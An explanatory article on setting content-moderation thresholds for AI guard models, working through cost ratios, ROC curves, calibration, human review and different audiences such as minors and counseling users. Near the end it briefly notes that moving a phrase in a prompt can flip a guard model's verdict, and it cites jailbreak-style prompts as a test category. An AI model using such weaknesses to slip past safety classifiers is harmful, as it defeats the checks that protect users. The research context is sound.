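# Setting content-moderation thresholds for different audiences and contexts

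## What a moderation threshold does

Content moderation means checking what people write or post against a set of rules and acting on violations. Human moderators still do some of this work, but there is far too much content for them to review it all, so most large services use software for the first pass. A classifier scores each message by how likely it is to break the rules or how severe the violation would be. The threshold is the score at or above which the system acts. Chatbot companies now run such classifiers, called guard models, on both what the user types and what the model writes back.

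Often one organization, the vendor, trains a guard model, and another, the deployer, puts it into a product and chooses its settings, including the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system stricter, so it catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones. Raising it reduces both numbers. Unless the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages perfectly, the deployer has to decide which mistakes to accept, and the answer may differ between a homework helper for twelve-year-olds, a counseling service and a university history course.

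### From score to action

In a sample request from Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Filters score the model's answer in four categories, and three of the scores are near zero. The fourth category, harassment, gets a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both in Google's "medium" band. The developer had set the filter to block anything rated "low" or higher, so the program receives an empty response and a code giving safety as the reason. If the developer had chosen to block only "high" ratings, the same text with the same scores would have gone through. The block looks like a mistake, because Google defines harassment as abuse aimed at another individual, and the universe is not an individual.

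A flag can lead to responses other than blocking. When a detector on Anthropic's chatbot Claude picks up talk of suicide or self-harm, the user sees a banner with helplines and a safety-planning tool. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and using or ignoring the resources does not affect the account. When OpenAI's software detects a possible risk that a teenager will self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless they have opted out.

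A flag can also send content to a person or a slower model for a second review. Son, Lew and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, describe two ways in which social media platforms divide the work between software and human moderators. For posts that users have reported, the software removes those it classifies as harmful with high confidence and passes the rest to people. For new posts, it approves those that are clearly harmless and people review the remainder. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using a second model as the reviewer for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier with a high catch rate selects the relevant material, and a reasoning model then evaluates it. A false positive from the classifier uses some extra computing time, rather than denying a user an answer as it would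 in a system that blocks outright.

### Policy, threshold and action

Someone who complains that a filter is too strict may be objecting to any of three decisions. The policy defines what counts as a violation, the threshold sets how confident the system must be before it acts, and the action is what it then does. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that most of the platforms interviewed separate detection from action. Software tags each item with what it detects, and separate business logic then blocks the item or sends it for review.

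Adjusting the threshold will not fix a wrong policy or a badly chosen action. A gaming forum cannot ban talk of cheating by lowering the threshold on a classifier that detects violence. If a refusal is the wrong reply to a person in distress, raising the threshold only makes refusals less frequent.

Severity scales make it harder to separate policy from threshold. Google scores likelihood and severity separately for this reason, since a text can be very likely to be mildly harmful, or unlikely to be harmful but grave if it is. Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm grade content as safe, low, medium or high, and the deployer picks the grade at which filtering begins. That choice works as a threshold in the software, but it sets how bad content has to be, so a deployer who moves from "medium" to "high" changes the policy without raising the level of certainty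 required.

The labels on such settings can also mislead. Microsoft's current documentation lists "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, although "low" flags everything from mild content upward and "high" flags only the worst. In an earlier version, Microsoft correctly described filtering low, medium and high content together as the strictest configuration. A deployer who trusted the newer label when building for children would pick "high" and let mild and moderate material through.

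Who makes each decision depends on the product. In OpenAI's free moderation service, OpenAI writes the policy as thirteen fixed categories, including harassment, intent to self-harm and graphic violence. The service returns a yes-or-no flag based on OpenAI's cut-off, along with the scores, so deployers can set their own cut-offs. Deployers also decide what action to take. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, a deployer's cut-off of 0.4 can flag different content than it did before.

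Deployers who use gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, also write the policy. The model takes the policy and the content as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made rules for teenagers to deployers who would rather not write them from scratch.

Other vendors keep some decisions for themselves. Microsoft lets customers choose the severity level, but for the models it sells directly, only approved customers may turn a filter off. Google blocks child sexual abuse material regardless of the deployer's settings. Deployers who keep the default settings also get very different moderation from the two vendors. On text models, Microsoft filters content of medium severity and above, while Google leaves its configurable filters off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models.

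### Measuring the two errors

A false positive is a harmless message that the system flags. A miss is a harmful message that it does not flag. Three ratios describe how often each happens:

$$\text{catch rate}=\frac{\text{harmful messages flagged}}{\text{all harmful messages}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless messages flagged}}{\text{all harmless messages}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{harmful messages flagged}}{\text{all messages flagged}}$$

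The catch rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, depends only on how the classifier handles harmful messages, and the false-positive rate only on how it handles harmless ones. Precision depends on both, so it changes with the base rate, the share of all messages in a setting that are harmful. The same classifier with the same threshold has lower precision where harm is rarer, because there are more harmless messages to flag by mistake and fewer harmful ones to catch.

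Each threshold gives a detector one catch rate and one false-positive rate, a pair called its operating point. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which introduces a detector of malicious speech, reports several. At a threshold of 0.10, the detector caught 98.45% of malicious recordings and flagged 0.45% of harmless ones. At 0.50 the figures were 97.67% and 0.15%, and at 0.70 they were 94.44% and 0%. The rates did not change between 0.20 and 0.35, presumably because no test recording scored in that range. A threshold value therefore means little until someone has measured its rates. Precision, the share of flagged recordings that were malicious, was 99.66% at 0.20, but the other figures imply that around three in ten test recordings were malicious. Most services would see a far smaller share, which would lower precision.

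The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the catch rate on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It begins in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where the system flags everything. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply before it levels off. Changing the threshold moves the deployer along the curve, but reaching a point above it requires a better classifier.

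Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, the AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting a tie as half). The AUC is a fair summary of how well a classifier ranks messages, but it doesn't show what happens at the one threshold the deployer will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example. The public code for a group of text-similarity guardrails estimated its rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. For one simple classifier, it reported a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while counting the messages directly gave 23 out of 1,500, or about 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations, and the error was unrelated to how well the classifiers ranked messages.

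Vendors do not always publish the numbers a deployer needs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the curve of precision against catch rate for each category its moderation model covers, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. It does not give a catch rate or false-positive rate for the flag itself, so a deployer who relies on the flag alone does not know its operating point until they test it on their own messages.

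A guard model can perform better at a threshold other than 0.5, the default developers commonly use. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark covering Southeast Asian languages and cultural contexts, tested other thresholds on two widely used guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. Both had their highest F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, at a threshold of around 0.1. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model given the same task, which flagged too much at every setting.

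F1 always gives precision and catch rate equal importance, which is itself a preference. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, picks the threshold with the best F1 among those that flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs. The paper presents the 1% limit as a deployment choice, based on operators' reports that above roughly that false-alarm rate, users tire of the alerts and begin to ignore or bypass the detector.

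### Minors, counseling and coursework

Before scoring any message, services for children and teenagers have to decide whether to treat the user as a minor. An age gate does this using the user's own declaration, a prediction or a check of documents, and stricter settings then apply to anyone classed as a minor. OpenAI blocks responses that its classifiers flag, with stronger protections for minors and for people who are not logged in. Anthropic admits only adults to Claude.ai, and its classifiers flag users who mention being under 18 so that reviewers can check. A miss may expose a child to something dangerous, while a false positive may keep a fifteen-year-old from an honest answer about puberty or send a frightening alert to a parent. Whether the alerts arrive when they should is disputed. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026)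 reports on an assessment by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose findings OpenAI rejects.

Counseling covers products built for emotional support and also general chatbots that people use for it. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, writes that millions of users, many of them undiagnosed or never in treatment, rely on such systems as their main or only mental health support. People come to these conversations to talk about despair, self-injury and abuse, so words that would stand out elsewhere are ordinary here. A mistaken flag is a small nuisance if it only adds a helpline banner, but it does more harm if it triggers a refusal, because that turns away someone who had just begun to talk.

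Coursework can require material that resembles a violation. History students write about genocide, medical students about overdoses, and literature students about murder and rape. Under Microsoft's published definitions, a reference to the Holocaust counts as medium-severity violence even when it endorses nothing, and the company's default text filter starts blocking at medium severity. The filter then wrongly blocks a student who did what the teacher asked. Misuse also occurs, and a student who wants instructions for something dangerous can always claim that they are for a class.

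### One classifier, three operating points

Suppose a vendor sells a classifier with three settings. STRICT catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. MIDDLE catches 85% and flags 1%. LENIENT catches 60% and flags 0.1%. A deployer runs 100,000 messages through the classifier. The base rate of harmful messages is 0.1%, so 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless.

| Operating point | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | All flags | Precision |
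|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRICT | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| MIDDLE | 85 | 15 | 999 | 1,084 | 7.8% |
| LENIENT | 60 | 40 | about 100 | about 160 | 37.5% |

At MIDDLE, only about one flag in thirteen is right, even though the false-positive rate of 1% would satisfy the limit in *Gate AI*. Harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones that 1% of them far outnumbers the 85% of harmful messages caught. At STRICT, one flag in fifty-four is right. If human reviewers checked every flag, they would read 5,090 messages at STRICT to find 95 harmful ones, and about 160 at LENIENT to find 60. Moving from LENIENT to MIDDLE catches 25 more harmful messages and flags about 900 more harmless ones. Moving from MIDDLE to STRICT catches only another 10 harmful messages and flags nearly 4,000 more harmless ones.

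The total number of mistakes is not enough to choose a threshold. STRICT produces 5,000 mistakes, MIDDLE 1,014 and LENIENT about 140. Switching the classifier off would produce only 100, fewer than any of the three, but all of them would be misses. Hardly anyone would accept that for a service used by children, so a miss must count for more than a false positive. How much more depends on who is writing and what the system does with a flag, so the best of the three thresholds may differ between a children's service, a counseling service and a history course.

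## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

Once a deployer has decided how many false positives are as bad as one miss, they can calculate the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation, which works for any two-class classifier. The derivation starts from a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each combination of decision and true class.

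| | Message is harmful | Message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | $C_{TP}$ | $C_{FP}$ |
| System leaves it alone | $C_{FN}$ | $C_{TN}$ |

The subscripts stand for true positive, false positive, false negative (a miss) and true negative. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of $pC_{TP}+(1-p)C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $pC_{FN}+(1-p)C_{TN}$. Flagging costs no more than leaving it alone when

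$$(1-p)(C_{FP}-C_{TN})\le p\,(C_{FN}-C_{TP})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula shrinks to

$$p^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the cost ratio, the number of false positives that are as bad as one miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it is 1/21, or 4.8%, and at 500 times it is 0.2%. If a miss is only half as bad as a false positive, the threshold rises to 67%. At 4.8%, the system flags many messages that are probably harmless, and it is right to do so. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards: a bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

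Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the threshold. A deployer therefore needs to estimate only a ratio, not the absolute cost of a missed message. The rule requires $p$ to be a true probability, which a guard model's raw score may not be. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey that gives the same rule, notes that poorly calibrated classifiers often do worse than they could when used with default thresholds.

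Elkan also requires a wrong decision about a message to cost more than the right one. If flagging a harmful message does no good, so that $C_{TP}$ is as large as $C_{FN}$, flagging nothing minimizes cost. If flagging a harmless message does no damage, flagging everything minimizes cost.

The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing an honest one costs $20. The formula gives a threshold for refusal of about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. By the same reasoning, a platform can use a lower threshold for posts that will reach more people, or for categories of more serious harm.

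### Costs need a common baseline

The German credit dataset, a set of records on loan applicants, comes with a cost matrix. Turning away a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. Elkan shows that these costs are inconsistent. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal, not 1 and 0.

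Suppose the bank sees one applicant of each of the four types. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. If it had made four good loans, it would have gained 4, a difference of 8. The matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6, because it measures the profit lost on a refused customer and the profit made on an accepted customer from different baselines.

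This error happens not to change the threshold. With either the faulty matrix or a corrected one, the bank should refuse when the risk of default reaches 1/6, because the formula uses only the difference in cost between the two decisions for each type of customer. The totals are still wrong, and could mislead a bank that used them to decide whether the classifier was worth buying.

A similar mistake can move the threshold itself. Suppose a deployer counts a blocked good answer as a loss of 1, a delivered good answer as a gain of 1, and a miss as a loss of 20. This counts the same good answer twice, so the threshold comes out at 2/22, or 9.1%, when it should be 4.8%. Elkan avoids this by measuring every outcome as a benefit or loss relative to the situation before the decision.

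### The cheapest setting for each audience

The vendor in the running example supplies three settings with known error rates, and no probabilities. The base rate then has to enter the calculation openly. Count a false positive as 1 and a miss as $r$, and call the base rate $\pi$. For every harmless message that passes through, a setting costs

$$w\times(1-\text{catch rate})+\text{false-positive rate},\qquad w=r\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

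The weight $w$ is the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of harm. STRICT costs $0.05w+0.05$ and MIDDLE costs $0.15w+0.01$, so they are equal at $w=0.4$. STRICT has the lowest cost from 0.4 to 19, MIDDLE from 0.036 to 0.4, and LENIENT from 0.00167 to 0.036. Below 0.00167, using no filter has the lowest cost, and above 19, blocking every message does.

The next table applies this to five cases, giving the cost of errors per 100,000 messages in units of one false positive. The base rates and cost ratios are illustrative assumptions. A false positive means something different in each case, so costs can be compared only within a row.

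| Case | Base rate | $r$ | $w$ | No filter | LENIENT | MIDDLE | STRICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult assistant | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 | 2,000 | **900** | 1,299 | 5,095 |
| Minors | 0.1% | 500 | 0.50 | 50,000 | 20,100 | 8,499 | **7,495** |
| Counseling, helpline prompt | 5% | 20 | 1.05 | 100,000 | 40,095 | 15,950 | **9,750** |
| Counseling, refusal | 5% | 0.5 | 0.026 | 2,500 | **1,095** | 1,325 | 4,875 |
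| Coursework | 0.01% | 20 | 0.0020 | 200 | **180** | 1,030 | 5,010 |

The adult assistant and the helpline prompt have the same cost ratio, so they have the same threshold of 4.8% if the scores are true probabilities. Their settings still differ because harm is fifty times as common in the counseling service, and a message with the same warning signs is more likely to be serious there.

Elkan's rule leads to the same choices if the deployer applies it to the extra flags each stricter setting adds. For the adult assistant, only 2.7% of the flags that MIDDLE adds to LENIENT's are correct. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so moving to MIDDLE isn't worthwhile. Of the flags that STRICT adds to MIDDLE's, 0.25% are correct. That is just above the 0.2% threshold for minors, so moving to STRICT is barely worthwhile for that audience.

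Two of the verdicts are sensitive to how much worse a miss is than a false positive. STRICT is the right choice for minors only if a miss is at least 400 times as bad. At 300 times, MIDDLE would be better. For coursework, the filter reduces the total harm from errors by only a tenth compared with having no filter, and if a miss were 16 times as bad as a false positive instead of 20, the service would be better off without it.

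A real classifier can easily be worse than no filter when harm is rare. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Hu found that the best moderator depends on the base rate and the cost ratio. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest false-positive rate, 5.7%, and missed 25% of harmful items. At those rates, it is better than no filter only when $w$ is above roughly 0.076, nearly four times the adult assistant's figure. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday traffic, since the benchmarks include harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

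### Different actions, different thresholds

The two counseling cases involve the same people and the same classifier but differ in what the system does with a flag. The four-cell formula shows how that could change the ratio from 20 to 0.5. If an unneeded helpline banner costs 1 unit, failing to respond to someone in danger costs 20, and a banner shown to the right person costs nothing, the ratio is 20. If the system refuses to continue instead, refusing someone who was in no danger might cost 10, because they lose the conversation they came for. Refusing someone who was in danger might cost 15, only a little better than missing them. The ratio is then (20 − 15)/(10 − 0), or 0.5, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 67%.

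On these numbers, a service that can only answer or refuse should refuse once the probability that the person is in danger reaches 67%. If the service can also show a banner, it should never refuse, because the banner does less harm than refusing whether or not the person is in danger.

When a harsher action is useful, one score can have several thresholds. Facebook hides a comment when its classifier's score for violence and incitement passes one threshold, and deletes the comment and warns the commenter when the score passes a higher one. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) compared comments that scored just above and just below each threshold, using 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the commenter and, in threads of up to 20 comments, by other people too. Hiding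 had small effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A correct deletion therefore does more good than removing one comment, which lowers $C_{TP}$ and the threshold for deleting. The study did not measure the cost of a wrongful deletion, so its results are not enough to set that threshold.

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to a medical chatbot. A model predicts whether the user will reject the chatbot's answer, and the system can withhold the answer or attach a warning. For withholding, the researchers chose a threshold that favors precision, and 88% of the flags were correct, with three false positives in the test set. For warnings, they chose thresholds that caught 94–99% of the answers users rejected. They accepted many more false alarms here because a user who sees a needless warning still gets the answer.

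Many published thresholds are not based on the harm that errors cause. *FlexGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model with scores from 0 to 100 and gives cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A deployer with labeled examples can instead pick the cut-off with the best F1. Neither method accounts for how harmful a mistake would be, so a deployer who adopts "strict" for a children's service can't tell whether it is strict enough.

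### When the costs are uncertain

Few deployers could say offhand whether a miss is 20 or 50 times as bad as a false positive. Doctors have the same difficulty, and *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a way to work out the ratio. A doctor might say she would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Her threshold is then 10%, and since nine of the ten biopsies find no dangerous cancer, she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A moderation team can ask itself how many flags it would accept to stop one harmful message.

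With the ratio in hand, the team can calculate the net benefit of a setting:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{harmful messages caught}}{\text{all messages}}-\frac{1}{r}\times\frac{\text{harmless messages flagged}}{\text{all messages}}$$

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the cost ratio as the exchange rate. For the adult assistant, LENIENT has a net benefit of 55 per 100,000 messages, equivalent to catching 55 harmful messages with no false alarms. MIDDLE's is 35 and STRICT's is −155. A decision curve plots net benefit for every threshold in a plausible range, alongside the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing. If one setting has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the team doesn't need to agree on an exact cost ratio.

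But the curves may cross within the range. Suppose the team running the children's service can agree only that a miss is between 200 and 800 times as bad as a false positive. At 200, choosing STRICT over MIDDLE loses the equivalent of 10 caught messages per 100,000. At 800, choosing MIDDLE over STRICT loses the equivalent of 5, so MIDDLE looks safer. But if the team expresses the same losses in false positives, the loss is about 2,000 for wrongly choosing STRICT and about 4,000 for wrongly choosing MIDDLE, so STRICT looks safer.

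Both calculations are correct. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit and expected cost always favor the same model at any one threshold, but that comparing or adding them across thresholds requires further assumptions. Counting in caught messages assumes that the value of a catch is fixed and the harm of a false positive is in doubt, while counting in false positives assumes the reverse. A team that knows roughly how much harm a blocked homework question does, but not how badly a miss could hurt a child, should count in false positives, which here favors STRICT.

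*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) introduced the cost curve, which also covers an uncertain base rate. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio, and the vertical axis shows expected cost. Each setting is a straight line, and the lowest line at any point is the best choice there. The lines for the running example cross at the values of $w$ worked out above. "Flag everything" and "flag nothing" have lines too, so the chart shows where a classifier is not worth using.

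Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, compress a range of costs into a single number. They begin with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Up to a constant factor, it equals the expected cost averaged over every possible threshold from 0 to 1. Most of those thresholds are irrelevant to any given service, so Flores and colleagues restrict the average to a plausible interval from $a$ to $b$:

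$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big[\text{mean}\,(y-\text{clip}(s))^2-\text{mean}\,(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the score, $y$ is the outcome, and "clip" raises any value below $a$ to $a$ and lowers any value above $b$ to $b$. If no plausible threshold is above 5%, messages scored 30% and 90% get the same treatment, and the clipped formula doesn't distinguish between them.

The restriction can change which model scores best. For a drug that reduces the risk of breast cancer, experts disagree on whether treatment should start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues adjusted one model to perform well around 2%. Of the four models they tested, it had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score within the disputed range.

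Averaging evenly over thresholds gives little weight to high cost ratios. For ratios from 20 to 500, the thresholds run from 4.8% down to 0.2%, and ratios above 100 take up only about 17% of that interval. A deployer who takes those high ratios seriously would do better with the paper's bounded version of log loss, which averages evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio and so gives ratios above 100 half the total weight. Both methods assume that an intervention costs the same whether or not it was needed, which would not hold for the counseling refusal above.

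Researchers seldom evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, fairness and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated such classifiers reported accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct. Accuracy treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, so the filter in the running example would score higher if it were switched off. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore little help to a deployer whose cost ratio is 20 or 500.

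### Human review between two thresholds

To work out which messages a person should review, a deployer can follow Perello Nieto, in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, and add a third option, "abstain", to the cost matrix. Suppose that a review costs $k$, in units of one false positive, and that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than leaving the message alone when $pr$ is greater than $k$, and cheaper than blocking it when $1-p$ is greater than $k$. The system therefore has two thresholds:

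$$\text{review from } p=\frac{k}{r}\quad\text{and block automatically from } p=1-k$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive and a review costs a fifth as much as a false positive, reviewers see every message with a 1% to 80% probability of being harmful. Without reviewers, the system would block every message at 4.8% or above. Review therefore spares many harmless messages and catches some harmful ones that the system would have allowed. The review band narrows as reviews get more expensive, and it disappears when a review costs about 0.95 times as much as a false positive. It also narrows if reviewers make mistakes.

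Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model moderates the content, a second model estimates the probability that the verdict is right, and people review the doubtful cases. The researchers put the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, so a case should go to review when the chance of error is above 64%. But their formula adds the cost of an error when the system trusts a wrong verdict, and also subtracts the same amount when a reviewer catches one. Elkan warned about mixing baselines in this way, and here it does lower the threshold, to a 32% chance of error if the scores are well calibrated.

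All of this assumes that the deployer can get as many reviews as the thresholds call for. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that in 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. When the number of reviews is fixed, the team should start with the cases where review helps most and work down until time runs out. The point where they stop becomes the lower threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) distinguishes setting a threshold by the score from setting it by the share of cases to flag. The second method depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that ranks cases well can be good enough even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

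A stricter setting can catch fewer harmful messages when reviewers can't read everything it flags. Suppose they can read 500 of the running example's 100,000 messages. LENIENT sends them about 160 messages, 60 of them harmful, and they read them all. MIDDLE sends 1,084, 85 of them harmful. If the reviewers read these in random order, they will get through fewer than half and find about 39 harmful ones. A deployer can avoid this by sorting the queue by score when tightening the threshold.

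Workload also varies from hour to hour, so fixed thresholds leave reviewers sometimes overloaded and sometimes idle. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that weighs the expected harm of deciding a post without review against the number of similar posts already waiting. When the queue is long, the algorithm admits only the posts that would gain most from review. In simulations, it did considerably better than rules that ignore the queue. It also accounts for how much posts of a given type vary, since two posts with the same average risk can differ in how much a human would learn from reviewing them. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook used simulation to look for good operating points, because the best use of reviewers depends on the thresholds across all its markets and queues together.

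Software can also give reviewers more time for the posts that need checking. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that nothing is wrong with them.

### Disputes over the cost ratio

The usual argument for comparing the harms of misses and false positives is that a deployer who sets any threshold has already done so. Many people will object to saying that showing a child instructions for self-harm is as bad as blocking 500 homework questions, because the two harms seem too different to put on one scale. But Vickers and colleagues point out that a prediction is no use for making a decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low. Capping false positives at 1%, as *Gate AI* does, implies a ratio without naming one. In the running example, the cap leads to MIDDLE,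 which at a base rate of 0.1% is the best choice only if a miss is between 36 and 400 times as bad as a false positive.

This reply shows that a deployer cannot avoid using a ratio, but not that adding up harms across people is fair. Someone might hold that no number of blocked questions could outweigh one child's serious injury. Taken literally, that view leads to a threshold of zero, which blocks every message. In the example, that policy minimizes total harm once a miss counts as much as about 19,000 false positives. Anyone who wants the service to exist has to accept some finite ratio.

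The objection is stronger against using a single ratio for every kind of harm, because no one ratio suits both a missed insult and a missed attempt to groom a child. Setting a separate threshold for each category solves much of this problem, provided that the classifier scores each category separately.

A harder problem is that the people who choose the ratio seldom suffer from either mistake. The doctor in the biopsy example sets her threshold after talking to the patient, who will live with the result. In moderation, a company weighs one person's blocked message against another person's exposure to harm. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave, and the cost of a review from reviewers' hourly pay. By that measure, leaving up a video that distressed thousands of viewers would have cost nothing if no customers left.

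Such a number works in Elkan's formula like any other. The formula does make the judgment easier to challenge if the deployer publishes the ratio and the measured error rates. If the company assumed that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a parents' group that thinks it is 500 times as bad could then work out whether its figure would change the setting. People would still disagree about the figure, and agreeing on one wouldn't settle whether the errors fall fairly on different groups of users.

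In January 2025, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated moderation systems, switched some of them off and added layers of review. It had been removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Meanwhile, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a spike in March and the second partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. It continued to proactively hide content such as bullying from teenagers. Meta reported both kinds of error but did not state how many wrongful removals it considered as bad as one harmful post left up.

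## What the score measures and how to check it locally

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a deployer minimizes expected harm by acting on any message with at least a 4.8% chance of being harmful. Using 0.048 as the threshold for a guard model's score works only if about 4.8% of the messages scored 0.048 really are harmful. Many guard models' scores are far from matching the actual rates, and some measure something other than probability. A deployer can correct the scores until they work as probabilities, or measure the error rates at several thresholds and compare the resulting harm directly. Both methods require labeled messages from the deployer's own service.

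### From tokens to a probability

Most guard models are language models that answer a question about a message with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces a word, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits for the two verdicts into a score by ignoring all the other tokens:

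$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}$$

Only the difference $d$ matters. If "unsafe" leads by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it leads by 6, the score is 0.998.

This formula doesn't guarantee a true probability. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to predict one verdict word lets it rely on telltale phrases and makes it overconfident. When they gave guard models a prompt a little at a time, the score often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

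### How far off the scores are

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to the verdict it chose, so a score of 0.03 counts as 97% confidence in "safe". It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

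Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model is 95% confident in every prediction and right 80% of the time, its ECE is 15%.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for model responses (MD-Judge), and they consider anything above 10% poor. Several of the models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard model can classify well and still give misleading probabilities. Some response scores also depended on the prompt, which the model wasn't being asked to judge. Llama Guard 3 gave a response consisting of a single space a 63% chance of being safe if the prompt was harmless and 16%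 if the prompt was harmful.

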